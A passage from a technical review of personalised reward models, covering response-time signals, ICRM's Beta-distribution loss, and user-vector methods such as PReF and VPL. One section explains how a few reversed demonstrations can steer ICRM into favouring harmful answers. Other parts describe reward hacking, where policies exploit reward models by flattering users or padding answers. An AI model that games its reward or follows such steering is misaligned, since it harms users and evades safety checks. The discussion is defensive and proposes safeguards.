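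Echenique and colleagues correct this by replacing 1/t with a weight that makes the average exactly v, even with one choice per person. If the boundaries are at b and −b, the weight for a fast choice is close to b/t − 1/b, so the correction mainly subtracts a constant from the simple ratio. The weight depends on b, which represents how much evidence a person wants before deciding. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate b from the same data, assuming everyone has the same b.

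The strongest case for using response times is that they reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) explains that they help most when preferences are strong, because users with moderately strong and very strong preferences make nearly identical choices, but those with very strong preferences decide faster. Response times add little when preferences are weak. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the weights, while the error of its response-time method grows only polynomially. In both papers the choice-only method still converges to the right answer, which fits the argument that binary labels identify the user.

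### Tests on simulated users and food choices

Sun and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated people. They drew the training users' weights from a mixture of two normal distributions and the new users' weights from a third. They ran the drift-diffusion process to produce choices and times, and trained both the one-layer network and a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model.

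| Model | Input | Familiar user types | New user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | Labels only | 0.936 | 0.783 |
| One-layer network | Labels and response times | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 | Labels only | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GPT-2 | Labels and response times | 0.905 | 0.875 |

With labels alone, accuracy was lower on new user types than on familiar ones, by 15 points for the one-layer network and 23 points for GPT-2. With response times, the one-layer network did about one point better on new types than on familiar ones, and GPT-2 did three points worse. Accuracy on familiar types fell by about six points for the one-layer network and two points for GPT-2.

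Sun and colleagues' theorem applies only to the one-layer network, not to GPT-2, which has many layers and is not limited to a fixed linear decoder. They take the similar pattern in both models as evidence that the binary labels cause the problem, but GPT-2's larger drop more likely occurred because it learned to recognise the two kinds of user in its training data, which was enough to do well on that data. Training GPT-2 with labels alone on a much wider range of users would test this. If the gap then closed, that would show the labels are sufficient.

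The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of response times. The models with response times learned to predict a number, the ratio of averages over K simulated people, while the others learned from binary labels. Averaging alone provides information about preference strength, so it may explain some of the improvement. The simulated times also followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which real people's times will not.

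The second experiment used real choices from 42 people, who each answered 60 to 200 questions. Each question offered two options, and each option contained two foods, one of which the participant would receive at random. Participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10. The features for an option were the participant's ratings of its two foods, plus the squares and product of those ratings. The researchers set aside a small group of participants as a new user type and trained GPT-2 on the rest.

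| Input | Participants | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Familiar | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Labels only | New | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| Labels and response times | Familiar | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| Labels and response times | New | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

With 16 demonstrations, response times raised accuracy by 7.4 points for new participants and 3.5 points for familiar ones, shrinking the gap between the two groups from 4.4 points to 0.5. With four demonstrations, which is closer to Nadia's situation, new participants gained only 2.4 points and the gap did not shrink.

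This is encouraging evidence that real response times carry usable information, but the task is much easier to personalise than a choice between two written answers. The features include each participant's ratings, so they indicate which foods a new person likes before the model receives any demonstrations. The model only has to learn how that person weighs the ratings in a gamble. A rule that always picked the option with the higher total rating would already adapt to individual tastes, and the paper does not compare its models with such a rule.

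### Timing people who are reading

Recording response times is technically easy. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can often recover them from time stamps, even in experiments designed for other purposes. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, though adding them would take little work.

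The times are harder to interpret because the formulas use only the time spent deciding, while the measured time also includes reading. Sawarni and colleagues explain that researchers often treat this extra time as constant for choices between images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. Suppose Nadia spends 30 seconds reading two answers, then two seconds deciding if her preference is strong or three if it is weak. The weak preference takes 50% longer to decide, but the total time rises by only 3%. A slightly longer answer or a brief interruption could easily hide the difference.

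Response times also vary between people and tasks for reasons unrelated to preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's choices, and uses only their order. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. The language-model experiment used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, to indicate how strong a preference was, so it does not show that the approach works for people reading long answers.

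Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably and suggest looking for other signals of preference strength. One candidate is the strength rating that annotators often give along with their choices. Giving one would take Nadia a little more effort, but her reading speed would not affect it.

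## A reward model that returns a Beta distribution

Nadia's three choices favour short answers, but a preference for plain language would explain them nearly as well. A scalar reward model can't represent this uncertainty. A margin of 0.8 between its scores for the bread answers means a 69% chance that she prefers the short one, whether the input contains three of her choices or three hundred. ICRM adds a second output, meant to represent how much evidence supports the 69%. Hong and colleagues also changed the training loss, and their experiments suggest that the new loss matters more than the new output.

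### Two outputs for each response

ICRM takes input in the format described earlier, with the demonstrations first and a single test response last. It processes the two test responses in separate passes, so it never compares them directly.

For each response, the head returns a utility u, which does the job of an ordinary score, and a confidence s. The four numbers for a pair combine into two:

μ = σ(u(short) − u(detailed))

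τ = softplus(s(short)) + softplus(s(detailed)) + 1

Softplus is the function ln(1 + exp(s)), which turns any number into a positive one. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

Here z is the probability that Nadia prefers the short answer. The distribution has mean μ, and a larger τ concentrates it more tightly around that mean. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 2, the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1.

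Suppose the short and detailed answers have utilities of 1.2 and 0.4 and confidences of 2 and 1. Then μ = σ(0.8) = 0.69 and τ = 2.13 + 1.31 + 1 = 4.44, so z has a standard deviation of 0.20. If τ were 82, the mean would still be 0.69, but the standard deviation would be 0.05.

The mean μ is still a Bradley-Terry probability, with the utility u in place of the score. The ranking depends only on which utility is higher, so τ does not affect it. Accuracy, mixture calibration error and hypervolume depend only on rankings, so the confidence output can improve them only indirectly, by changing what the network learns in training.

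Hong and colleagues trained ICRM from Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, so that the models would start with fewer built-in preferences. The training data was Skywork-Preferences-v0.2, a mixture of four datasets that cover safety, general helpfulness and other subjects. Each input contained 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. They trained for one pass through the data, in 512 updates of 128 examples each.

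### A loss with two parts

The first part of the loss, the reconstruction term, is the average of −ln z over the Beta distribution, where z now stands for the probability of the response that the label marks as chosen. It has an exact formula:

reconstruction term = ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ)

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and standard software computes it directly. In the bread example, the reconstruction term is 0.43 if Nadia chose the short answer, while the Bradley-Terry loss at the same mean is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The reconstruction term is always larger because spreading z around its mean raises the average of −ln z. The gap closes as τ grows, so training on this term alone pushes τ towards infinity, where the term becomes the Bradley-Terry loss.

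The second part penalises distributions that differ from the uniform one. It is the KL divergence from Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) to Beta(1, 1), multiplied by λ/N, where N is the number of demonstrations and λ is 0.1 in the main experiments:

loss = ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ) + (λ/N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

The divergence in the bread example is 0.31. With one demonstration the penalty adds 0.03 to the loss, and with 16 it adds 0.002. The penalty is meant to keep the model's output close to the uniform distribution when there are few demonstrations, and to let it become more confident as they accumulate. Hong and colleagues use the uniform distribution because they have no better starting belief for each pair. They suggest that votes from several preference models could provide one.

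### Where the optimum lies

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the ICRM loss has a minimum even for a pair with a single label. Writing q for the Beta distribution and w for λ/N, the loss can take the form

loss = w × KL(q ‖ Beta(1 + 1/w, 1)) + constant

A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match, so the best q is Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). That gives

τ = 2 + N/λ

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

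| Demonstrations | Best τ (λ = 0.1) | Best μ | Margin between utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 82 | 0.988 | 4.39 |
| 16 | 162 | 0.994 | 5.08 |

If training overshoots, the penalty narrows the margin. For a model with one demonstration, μ = 0.99 and τ = 12, the Bradley-Terry gradient would still widen the margin, with magnitude 0.01, whereas the ICRM gradient narrows it, with magnitude 0.74.

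The formulas also show how far the method departs from textbook Bayesian inference, in which a uniform prior and one observed choice give Beta(2, 1), with a mean of two thirds. ICRM's loss gives this result when λ and N are both 1. With λ = 0.1, it counts the single label on the test pair as ten labels, or as 80 if there are eight demonstrations. Most of the confidence at the optimum therefore comes from the developer's choice of λ.

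The same algebra covers pairs on which people disagree. If a share p of labels favours one response and the input doesn't indicate who is choosing, the best distribution is Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ). For a 70/30 split, the mean is 0.667 with one demonstration and 0.695 with eight, slightly closer to 50% than the true share. But τ is 12 and 82, the same as when everyone agrees. At the optimum, τ depends only on the number of demonstrations, so eight contradictory choices would produce the same confidence as eight consistent ones.

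Hong and colleagues prove that this optimum is unique for one comparison with a fixed set of demonstrations, assuming training can set μ and τ freely. A real network must compute both from weights shared across all pairs, and when used, it must predict a label it has not seen. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum or that the prediction for a new pair has the right sign.

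It also gives no reason to expect steerability, because the labels in the demonstrations don't appear in the formulas. A network could reach the optimum on its training data by always preferring safe answers and counting the demonstrations, without using their labels. The measured τ did rise with the number of demonstrations on a safety dataset, but the loss rewards that increase. Comparing accuracy on high-τ and low-τ pairs with the same number of demonstrations would better test whether the confidence is informative.

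### Reversed and mixed labels

The best evidence that ICRM uses the labels comes from the reversal tests on SafeRLHF, which contains preferences about safe answers, and HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Hong and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the same dataset as the test pairs and averaged the results over four seeds. The first version of their paper gives the full scores. The "net" columns use the earlier formula to calculate the share of pairs on which the prediction followed the labels.

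| Demonstrations | SafeRLHF standard (%) | SafeRLHF reversed (%) | Net (%) | HHH standard (%) | HHH reversed (%) | Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9 | 54.8 | 24 | 64.6 | 62.7 | 27 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 63 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 41 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 76 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 67 |
| 32 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 78 | 88.9 | 86.2 | 75 |

With two demonstrations, ICRM preferred the harmful answer on four pairs in five. In the latest version, which goes up to 64 demonstrations, agreement with reversed labels reaches 89%. This flexibility did not reduce accuracy on the original labels much. Three static scalar models scored between 87.2% and 89.8% on SafeRLHF and between 86.4% and 91.8% on HHH Alignment, and ICRM with 32 demonstrations falls within both ranges.

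The model's headline figures differ between two versions of the paper's abstract. The first, from February 2026, claims gains of 34% on SafeRLHF, 9% on RM-Bench and 4% in hypervolume. The 34% figure matches the rise in accuracy on reversed labels from 54.8% to 88.4%, although the abstract does not mention reversed labels. The 9% figure matches the rise on RM-Bench between one and 32 demonstrations. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, instead gives the rise from 60.5% to 70.8%, which includes the later test with 64 demonstrations.

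In the test that applies mixed safety demonstrations to moral dilemmas, mixture calibration error fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. Both values are far below the 0.27 that a model can get by ignoring its input. The share of reversed preferences also rose steadily with the share of reversed labels, as expected if the model matches proportions rather than simply following the majority.

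The improvement between eight and 64 demonstrations is less informative. If each reversed share is rounded to the nearest possible value, a model that matched the actual proportion perfectly would score 0.027 with eight demonstrations and 0.003 with 64. That difference is about as large as ICRM's whole improvement, so the extra demonstrations may not have helped the model.

Hypervolume on the two kinds of safety prompt in RM-Bench also grew with more demonstrations. For the Qwen version, it was 0.94 with four, 0.98 with 16 and 0.99 with 32. The static Skywork model's accuracies already give 0.92, so little of this score requires steering. The comparison between base models also suggests that a high hypervolume doesn't require much steering. The Llama version covered a wide range of trade-offs between answering and refusing, but the Qwen version, which had mixes with high accuracy on both,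 got the higher hypervolume at every number of demonstrations.

### Against a model that needs no demonstrations

On RM-Bench, the demonstrations and the test pairs both express widely shared standards, and a static model is a serious competitor.

| Model | Chat (%) | Safety (%) | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 demonstration | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
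| ICRM, 8 demonstrations | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| ICRM, 64 demonstrations | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| BTRM, no demonstrations | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

ICRM's final lead of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation across its four seeds, which is 1.0. Most of its ten-point rise is recovery from a poor start. With one demonstration, it scored below 50% on chat, and its chat results varied by 12.6 points between seeds, presumably because they depended heavily on which example it was given. The training seems to have left ICRM with weak default preferences. That helps when a user wants something unusual, but it makes ICRM a worse choice than a static model for a user with typical preferences who has supplied only one or two examples.

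The two models also have different backbones. BTRM has 8 billion parameters and comes from Llama 3.1, while this ICRM has 4 billion and comes from the newer Qwen3. Both learned from the same preference data. ICRM's method could explain why it matches a model twice its size, but so could a better base model. Training an ordinary static scalar model from Qwen3-4B-Base on the same pairs would show which.

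### What the KL penalty contributes

The ablation comes closer to a fair comparison. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in four ways on the same data with the same demonstration format. They used ordinary Bradley-Terry training with demonstrations in the input, ICRM without the KL penalty, ICRM with a constant penalty weight of 0.1, and full ICRM with a weight of 0.1/N.

| Demonstrations | Training method | Mixture calibration error | Root-mean-square error | Hypervolume, SafeRLHF | Hypervolume, RM-Bench |
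|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 4 | ICRM, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 4 | ICRM, constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 4 | ICRM, penalty divided by N | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 16 | Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 16 | ICRM, no penalty | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 16 | ICRM, constant penalty | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
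| 16 | ICRM, penalty divided by N | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 32 | Bradley-Terry | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 32 | ICRM, no penalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 32 | ICRM, constant penalty | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 32 | ICRM, penalty divided by N | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The context-trained scalar model scored between 0.25 and 0.27 on mixture calibration error, about what a model could get by ignoring its demonstrations. The Beta model trained without the penalty did no better. This is expected because the reconstruction term turns into the Bradley-Terry loss as τ grows, and without the penalty nothing keeps τ small.

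Adding the penalty improved every measure at every number of demonstrations. Dividing the penalty by N mattered much less. The constant penalty did better with four demonstrations, the two were almost equal with 16, and the divided penalty did better with 32. The model also improved with more demonstrations under the constant penalty, so it does not need the division to benefit from them.

These scores don't prove that the scalar model ignored the labels. A model could keep the original preference on every pair until at least 70% of the labels were reversed, then reverse all its rankings. It would be using the labels, but its errors would be 0.25 and 0.31, close to those in the table. The scalar model's hypervolume of 0.35 on SafeRLHF is a hint that it did use its demonstrations, because a model that ignored them could not exceed 0.25 if helpfulness and safety disagreed on every test pair.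 On real data, however, the two often agree, which would also raise the hypervolume. The scalar model's accuracy on fully reversed labels would show whether it used them.

It is unclear why the penalty helps, but it may do so by keeping built-in preferences weak. With a constant weight of 0.1, the best margin on a training pair is 2.4, whereas Bradley-Terry training would keep widening it. Demonstrations can reverse a small built-in margin more easily than a large one, as the margin formula for scalar models showed.

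If this is the reason, the Beta distribution may be unnecessary. A developer could train an ordinary context-trained scalar model on softened labels, which give the chosen response a 0.917 probability of being preferable instead of 1. The best margin would again be 2.4, with one output per response and no digamma functions. The ablation doesn't include such a model, so it cannot separate the value of a Beta distribution from the value of limiting the margins.

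### How ICRM came to follow labels

Hong and colleagues don't mention reversing any labels in ICRM's training data, and the paper doesn't link to code that could be checked. From their account, it appears that safe answers were labeled as better than harmful ones in both the demonstrations and the pair to be judged. The model could have fitted that data by ranking the safe answer first and ignoring the demonstrations, yet the trained model reversed its preference after two demonstrations.

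The model may adapt by scoring a response on how closely it resembles the chosen and rejected texts in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues assume that each source dataset has a consistent standard, which suggests that the demonstrations in a training input usually came from the same source as the test pair. Good responses would then tend to resemble the chosen texts and bad ones the rejected texts, so scoring by resemblance would work well in training. It would also follow reversed labels automatically, because a harmful answer resembles other harmful answers, which are now labeled "chosen".

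Text matching should work best when the two kinds of response look different, as refusals and harmful instructions do. On RM-Bench, ICRM's safety accuracy passed 91% with two demonstrations. Its accuracy in mathematics, where a wrong proof can look much like a right one, rose only from 58.0% to 62.1% between one and 64 demonstrations. This is weak evidence that ICRM is matching text, because mathematics is also harder for the static models. Reversing the labels on the mathematics pairs would be a better test. If ICRM could learn to prefer wrong solutions, it would have to be judging correctness and not just resemblance.

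Some of the ability may come from the base model. Language models can learn reversed labels from examples in the input, although *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed far more examples to reverse the labels in a financial sentiment task than to take on a persona. ICRM's task may be easier because "chosen" has no fixed connection to safety or harm, whereas calling good news "negative" contradicts the ordinary meaning of the word.

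The small scalar models that Wang and colleagues trained changed only 14% of their predictions when labels changed, even though their training data included users with opposing preferences. Those models had at most about a quarter as many parameters as ICRM, and they had to distinguish a preference for honesty from one for helpfulness, which is harder to detect in the text than a refusal. Answer length is easy to detect, so Nadia and Tom should be a favourable case for ICRM. But Hong and colleagues took their criteria from whole datasets rather than from individual people, whose choices will seldom be as uniform.

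### Over-optimisation and the mathematics test

Hong and colleagues present the KL penalty as a remedy for over-optimisation, which happens when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 demonstration of over-optimisation in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Researchers scored a policy's answers with the reward model used for training and with a stronger one that stood in for human judgement. The gap between the two scores grew as training continued. Policies that exploit a reward model often flatter the user or write needlessly long answers.

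ICRM's penalty applies earlier, while the reward model is learning, and stops it from becoming ever more certain about its training labels. But a moderate margin can still have the wrong sign, and a policy that tries thousands of answers will tend to find the ones the reward model overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a lasting remedy has to combine limits on policy drift with a better-behaved reward, because neither is enough alone.

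The usual limit on drift is also a KL penalty, but it compares the policy with its starting point and does not involve Beta distributions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested it on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training without any such limit usually improved only modestly on the starting policy. The KL penalty did reasonably well, and penalising large gradients did better, especially when the reward model was weak.

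A reward model's uncertainty can help at this stage if it lowers the reward for doubtful answers. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for this. If the reward for a response has a normal distribution, and κ is the weight of the penalty on policy drift, then

cautious reward = mean − variance / (2κ)

With κ = 0.5, an answer with mean 2.0 and variance 0.5 gets a reward of 1.5, and one with mean 1.8 and variance 0.1 gets 1.7, so the policy learns to prefer the second. The rule helps only if the variance is high where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* describes an earlier design intended to achieve this, in which uncertainty grows as responses move away from the training data. ICRM's loss has no comparable mechanism, since the best τ depends only on the number of demonstrations.

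For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues combine ICRM's outputs in a different way, which they call a heuristic:

reward = softplus(s) × u

Like a Bradley-Terry score, u has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every utility leaves μ and τ unchanged, but it can change the order of these rewards. Suppose answer A has a utility of 1.0 and a softplus confidence of 2, while answer B has a utility of 0.8 and a confidence of 3. The rewards are 2.0 and 2.4, so B ranks higher. Subtracting 1 from both utilities changes the rewards to 0 and −0.6, so A ranks higher. The cautious rule avoids this problem because a constant shifts both rewards equally. If ICRM's confidence is nearly the same for every answer to a prompt, the heuristic will rank answers almost exactly as u does, which removes both the problem and any benefit from using the confidence.

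For the mathematics test, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each problem (eight here) and compares their rewards. ICRM received eight demonstrations, each pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem outside the training set. The researchers then measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward during training | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
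|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2 |
| Exact-match verifier | 50.4 |
| BTRM | 51.4 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8 |

ICRM with λ = 0.1 beat BTRM by 2.4 points, or 12 problems. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the lead is not convincing. ICRM with λ = 0.5 came last among the four rewards, although its scores had beforehand correlated with correctness almost as strongly as those of the λ = 0.1 version (0.685 against 0.691) and more strongly than BTRM's (0.663).

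A learned reward could beat a program that checks the final answer because it may provide some useful guidance on hard problems. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the eight answers. When all eight are wrong, the verifier gives them the same reward, but a learned score still ranks them.

The experiment provides little evidence about over-optimisation, because the correlations describe answers from the starting model, and over-optimisation arises later, as the model trains against the reward. The run used no penalty on policy drift, so it could have been a demanding test. Plotting ICRM's reward against true accuracy over a much longer run, with BTRM for comparison, would show whether the KL penalty delays the point at which reward and accuracy diverge.

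### Steering towards harmful answers

The reversal tests also demonstrate misuse, since the reversed labels on SafeRLHF reward harmful answers. ICRM adds little to what someone who controls the whole system can already do. Negating BTRM's score gives a model that prefers the harmful answer on 87.2% of SafeRLHF pairs, about as often as ICRM does with reversed demonstrations. The new risk comes from people who cannot modify the model but can supply demonstrations. If a service used ICRM to pick the best of 16 answers for each user, two well-chosen comparisons might make it pick the most harmful one.

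A user might cause a milder version of this by accident. In the RM-Bench test with mixed demonstrations, examples that favoured answering harmless questions also made ICRM less accurate at refusing harmful ones. Someone who keeps rejecting needless refusals could therefore weaken the model's preference for necessary ones.

Hong and colleagues propose restricting access to unsafe demonstrations, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters or refusal rules active whatever preference the model infers. Screening the demonstrations would catch open attempts at misuse, but it would probably miss a user who dislikes needless refusals, because that user's examples are all harmless. Screening by subject matter would also be unreliable, because preferences from the safety demonstrations carried over to moral dilemmas.

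The filter that ignores the inferred preference looks like the strongest of these safeguards. A static model suits that job because it receives no demonstrations that could change its judgement. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would be a poor choice, since its scores offer no reliable cut-off for blocking an answer. A classifier trained to label answers as safe or unsafe would give the service a threshold, and ICRM could then rank only the answers that pass it.

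## Storing preferences in a user vector or in temporary weights

ICRM must have Nadia's record in its input every time it scores an answer. A system can instead process her choices once, store the result as a set of numbers, and reuse those numbers for every later answer. The numbers may form a user vector that personalises a shared reward model, or they may temporarily change some of the model's weights. Either way, the model still gives each response one score and converts the margin between two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. In several of these designs, each demonstration's label sets the sign of its contribution to the stored numbers, so the model can't use the texts while ignoring the labels, as small scalar models seem to do when the demonstrations are in their input.

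### Shared features and personal weights

The simplest design uses the same linear model of a user that Sun and colleagues analysed. A wider final layer replaces the scalar head and returns a short list of shared features φ(x, y), and each user has personal weights w:

score for this user = w · φ(x, y)

The Bradley-Terry formula applies unchanged to these personal scores. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, w depends on the user, so Nadia and Tom can get different rankings of the same pair.

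A new user's weights can be found by logistic regression on that user's pairs, with the features held fixed. Suppose the features are brevity and plainness, and in each of the three earlier pairs the short answer scores 1 higher on brevity and 0.5 higher on plainness. Nadia's labels all agree, so her weights would grow without limit unless the loss included a penalty. With a penalty of half the squared length of w, her weights are (0.80, 0.40). If the short bread answer scores 1 higher on brevity than the long one and the two are equally plain, its margin is 0.80, which gives a 69% probability that she prefers it.

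Tom's weights are (−0.80, −0.40), and his probability is 31%. Swapping every label has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of w, so the fitted preference reverses exactly. The fit does not show whether Nadia chose for brevity, plainness or both, because it divides the weight between them according to how much her pairs differed on each.

### Learning the features

Two groups published this design in March 2025. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues call it a reward-feature model (RFM) in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call theirs PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Both methods fit the shared features and every rater's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The data must show which labels came from the same person but need not identify that person.

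Barreto and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 pairs of answers labelled by synthetic raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of rater. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 raters who were absent from training, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of their preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same comparisons as text, did no better than chance.

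The researchers also refitted only the last layer of an ordinary static scalar reward model to each rater's ten comparisons. The refitted model did no better than the original, which suggests that training on pooled labels had not produced features that separate one rater from another. A developer who already has such a model probably can't add user vectors to it without retraining it on data that distinguishes the raters.

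The synthetic raters suited the method because their preferences were sums of likes and dislikes, as the model assumes. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real people. With 50 comparisons from a stand-in not used in training, RFM matched or beat the non-personalized model in most cases.

They also proved a bound on how far the training loss can be from the loss over the whole population. Collecting more comparisons from each rater cannot remove part of this bound, but adding raters shrinks that part towards zero, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a new rater. This helps the model cover the population, but a single comparison gives it very little from which to fit a rater's personal vector.

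PReF fits features and user weights jointly, and training can drift to useless solutions because many joint changes, such as doubling all the features and halving all the weights, leave every score unchanged. To address this, Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, finds the few patterns that explain most of the table, and these supply the starting features and weights. Training then refines them with a penalty on large user weights. Results varied much more between runs when either the starting point or the penalty was left out.

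Filling the table requires many users to judge the same pairs. Existing datasets rarely have such overlap, so the researchers had GPT-4o simulate 84 users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal". When GPT-4 later described the main dimensions that PReF had learned, one was "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", the feature that separates Nadia from Tom.

PReF also picks which pairs to show a new user, choosing the pair whose margin is most uncertain given the user's answers so far. In the example with two features, Nadia would next compare a plainer but longer response with a shorter but less plain one, which would help to show which quality she values. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 answers.

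Because the score is a weighted sum, developers can also control parts of it. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety. A large enough weight on the safety feature, the same for every user, would prevent a user's demonstrations from making the model favour harmful answers, as reversed labels did with ICRM.

### A trial with volunteers

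Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on real people, which is rare in this literature. They recruited 28 volunteers according to the main text, but an appendix reports results for 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a science or engineering background. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised revision of that answer.

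The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The features came entirely from simulated users, so the result is encouraging evidence that such features carry over to real people. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, possibly because none of the seven traits in the simulated data mattered much to them.

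The study does not isolate the effect of the user vector. To personalise an answer, the system had GPT-4o write many revisions in different styles and picked the one that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Some styles may have pleased most volunteers more than the baseline did. Choosing revisions with another volunteer's weights would have shown how much of the 67% depended on using the volunteer's own weights.

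A simulated test compared PReF, which personalises answers using a user's choices, with following the instructions that participants in the PRISM dataset had written for language models. Answers that followed the instructions beat non-personalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. A language model playing the participants both made the choices and judged the answers, so real participants might not favour PReF by as much.

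### Inferring the vector in one pass

Logistic regression needs a small optimisation for every new user. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead uses a second neural network, called an encoder, which takes a user's labelled pairs as input and outputs the vector directly. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) motivates VPL with a case much like the bread example, in which one group of users wants detailed answers and another wants concise ones.

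The encoder returns a normal distribution over possible vectors z, with a mean and a variance for each entry, so that it can express doubt about the user. The reward model, called the decoder, takes a sample of z along with the prompt and response. Training minimises

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β × KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with a personal score. The second penalizes the encoder for moving away from a standard normal distribution, which represents no knowledge of the user. Poddar and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty to decide which question to ask next. They report that VPL predicted preferences 10 to 25% better than earlier methods on their language datasets.

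Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use an encoder that accepts any number of pairs. It borrows from neural processes, a family of networks that learn to predict a whole function from a few of its points. One network encodes each labelled pair separately, the system averages the results, and a second network turns the average into the user vector:

z = h₂( (1/N) × Σ h₁(chosenⱼ, rejectedⱼ) )

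The order of the pairs doesn't affect the vector, and its length is the same for three pairs or three hundred. On an artificial task with two kinds of user, accuracy rose from 75.2% with no pairs to 80.0% with one, 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten. The researchers then used answers scored for helpfulness and honesty, keeping only pairs on which a user who valued helpfulness would disagree with one who valued honesty. An ordinary shared model got 50% of these right. With ten demonstrations, the new model was nearly as accurate as two separate models, each trained for one kind of user.

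Disagreement also determines how much a demonstration reveals. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider two equally common users who each follow a single score without error, where the two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ. After one choice, the best possible guess about which user made it is wrong with probability

error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

This error equals half the share of pairs on which the two users agree, because when both would make the same choice, one can only guess at random which user made it. At a correlation of 0.7, they disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and the error is 37%. Nadia and Tom disagreed on all three pairs, so their records are unusually informative. Agreement in the training data is also harmful. A model trained on pairs that divided the users only half the time adapted significantly worse than models trained on pairs that divided them more often.

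### Why a user vector can end up empty

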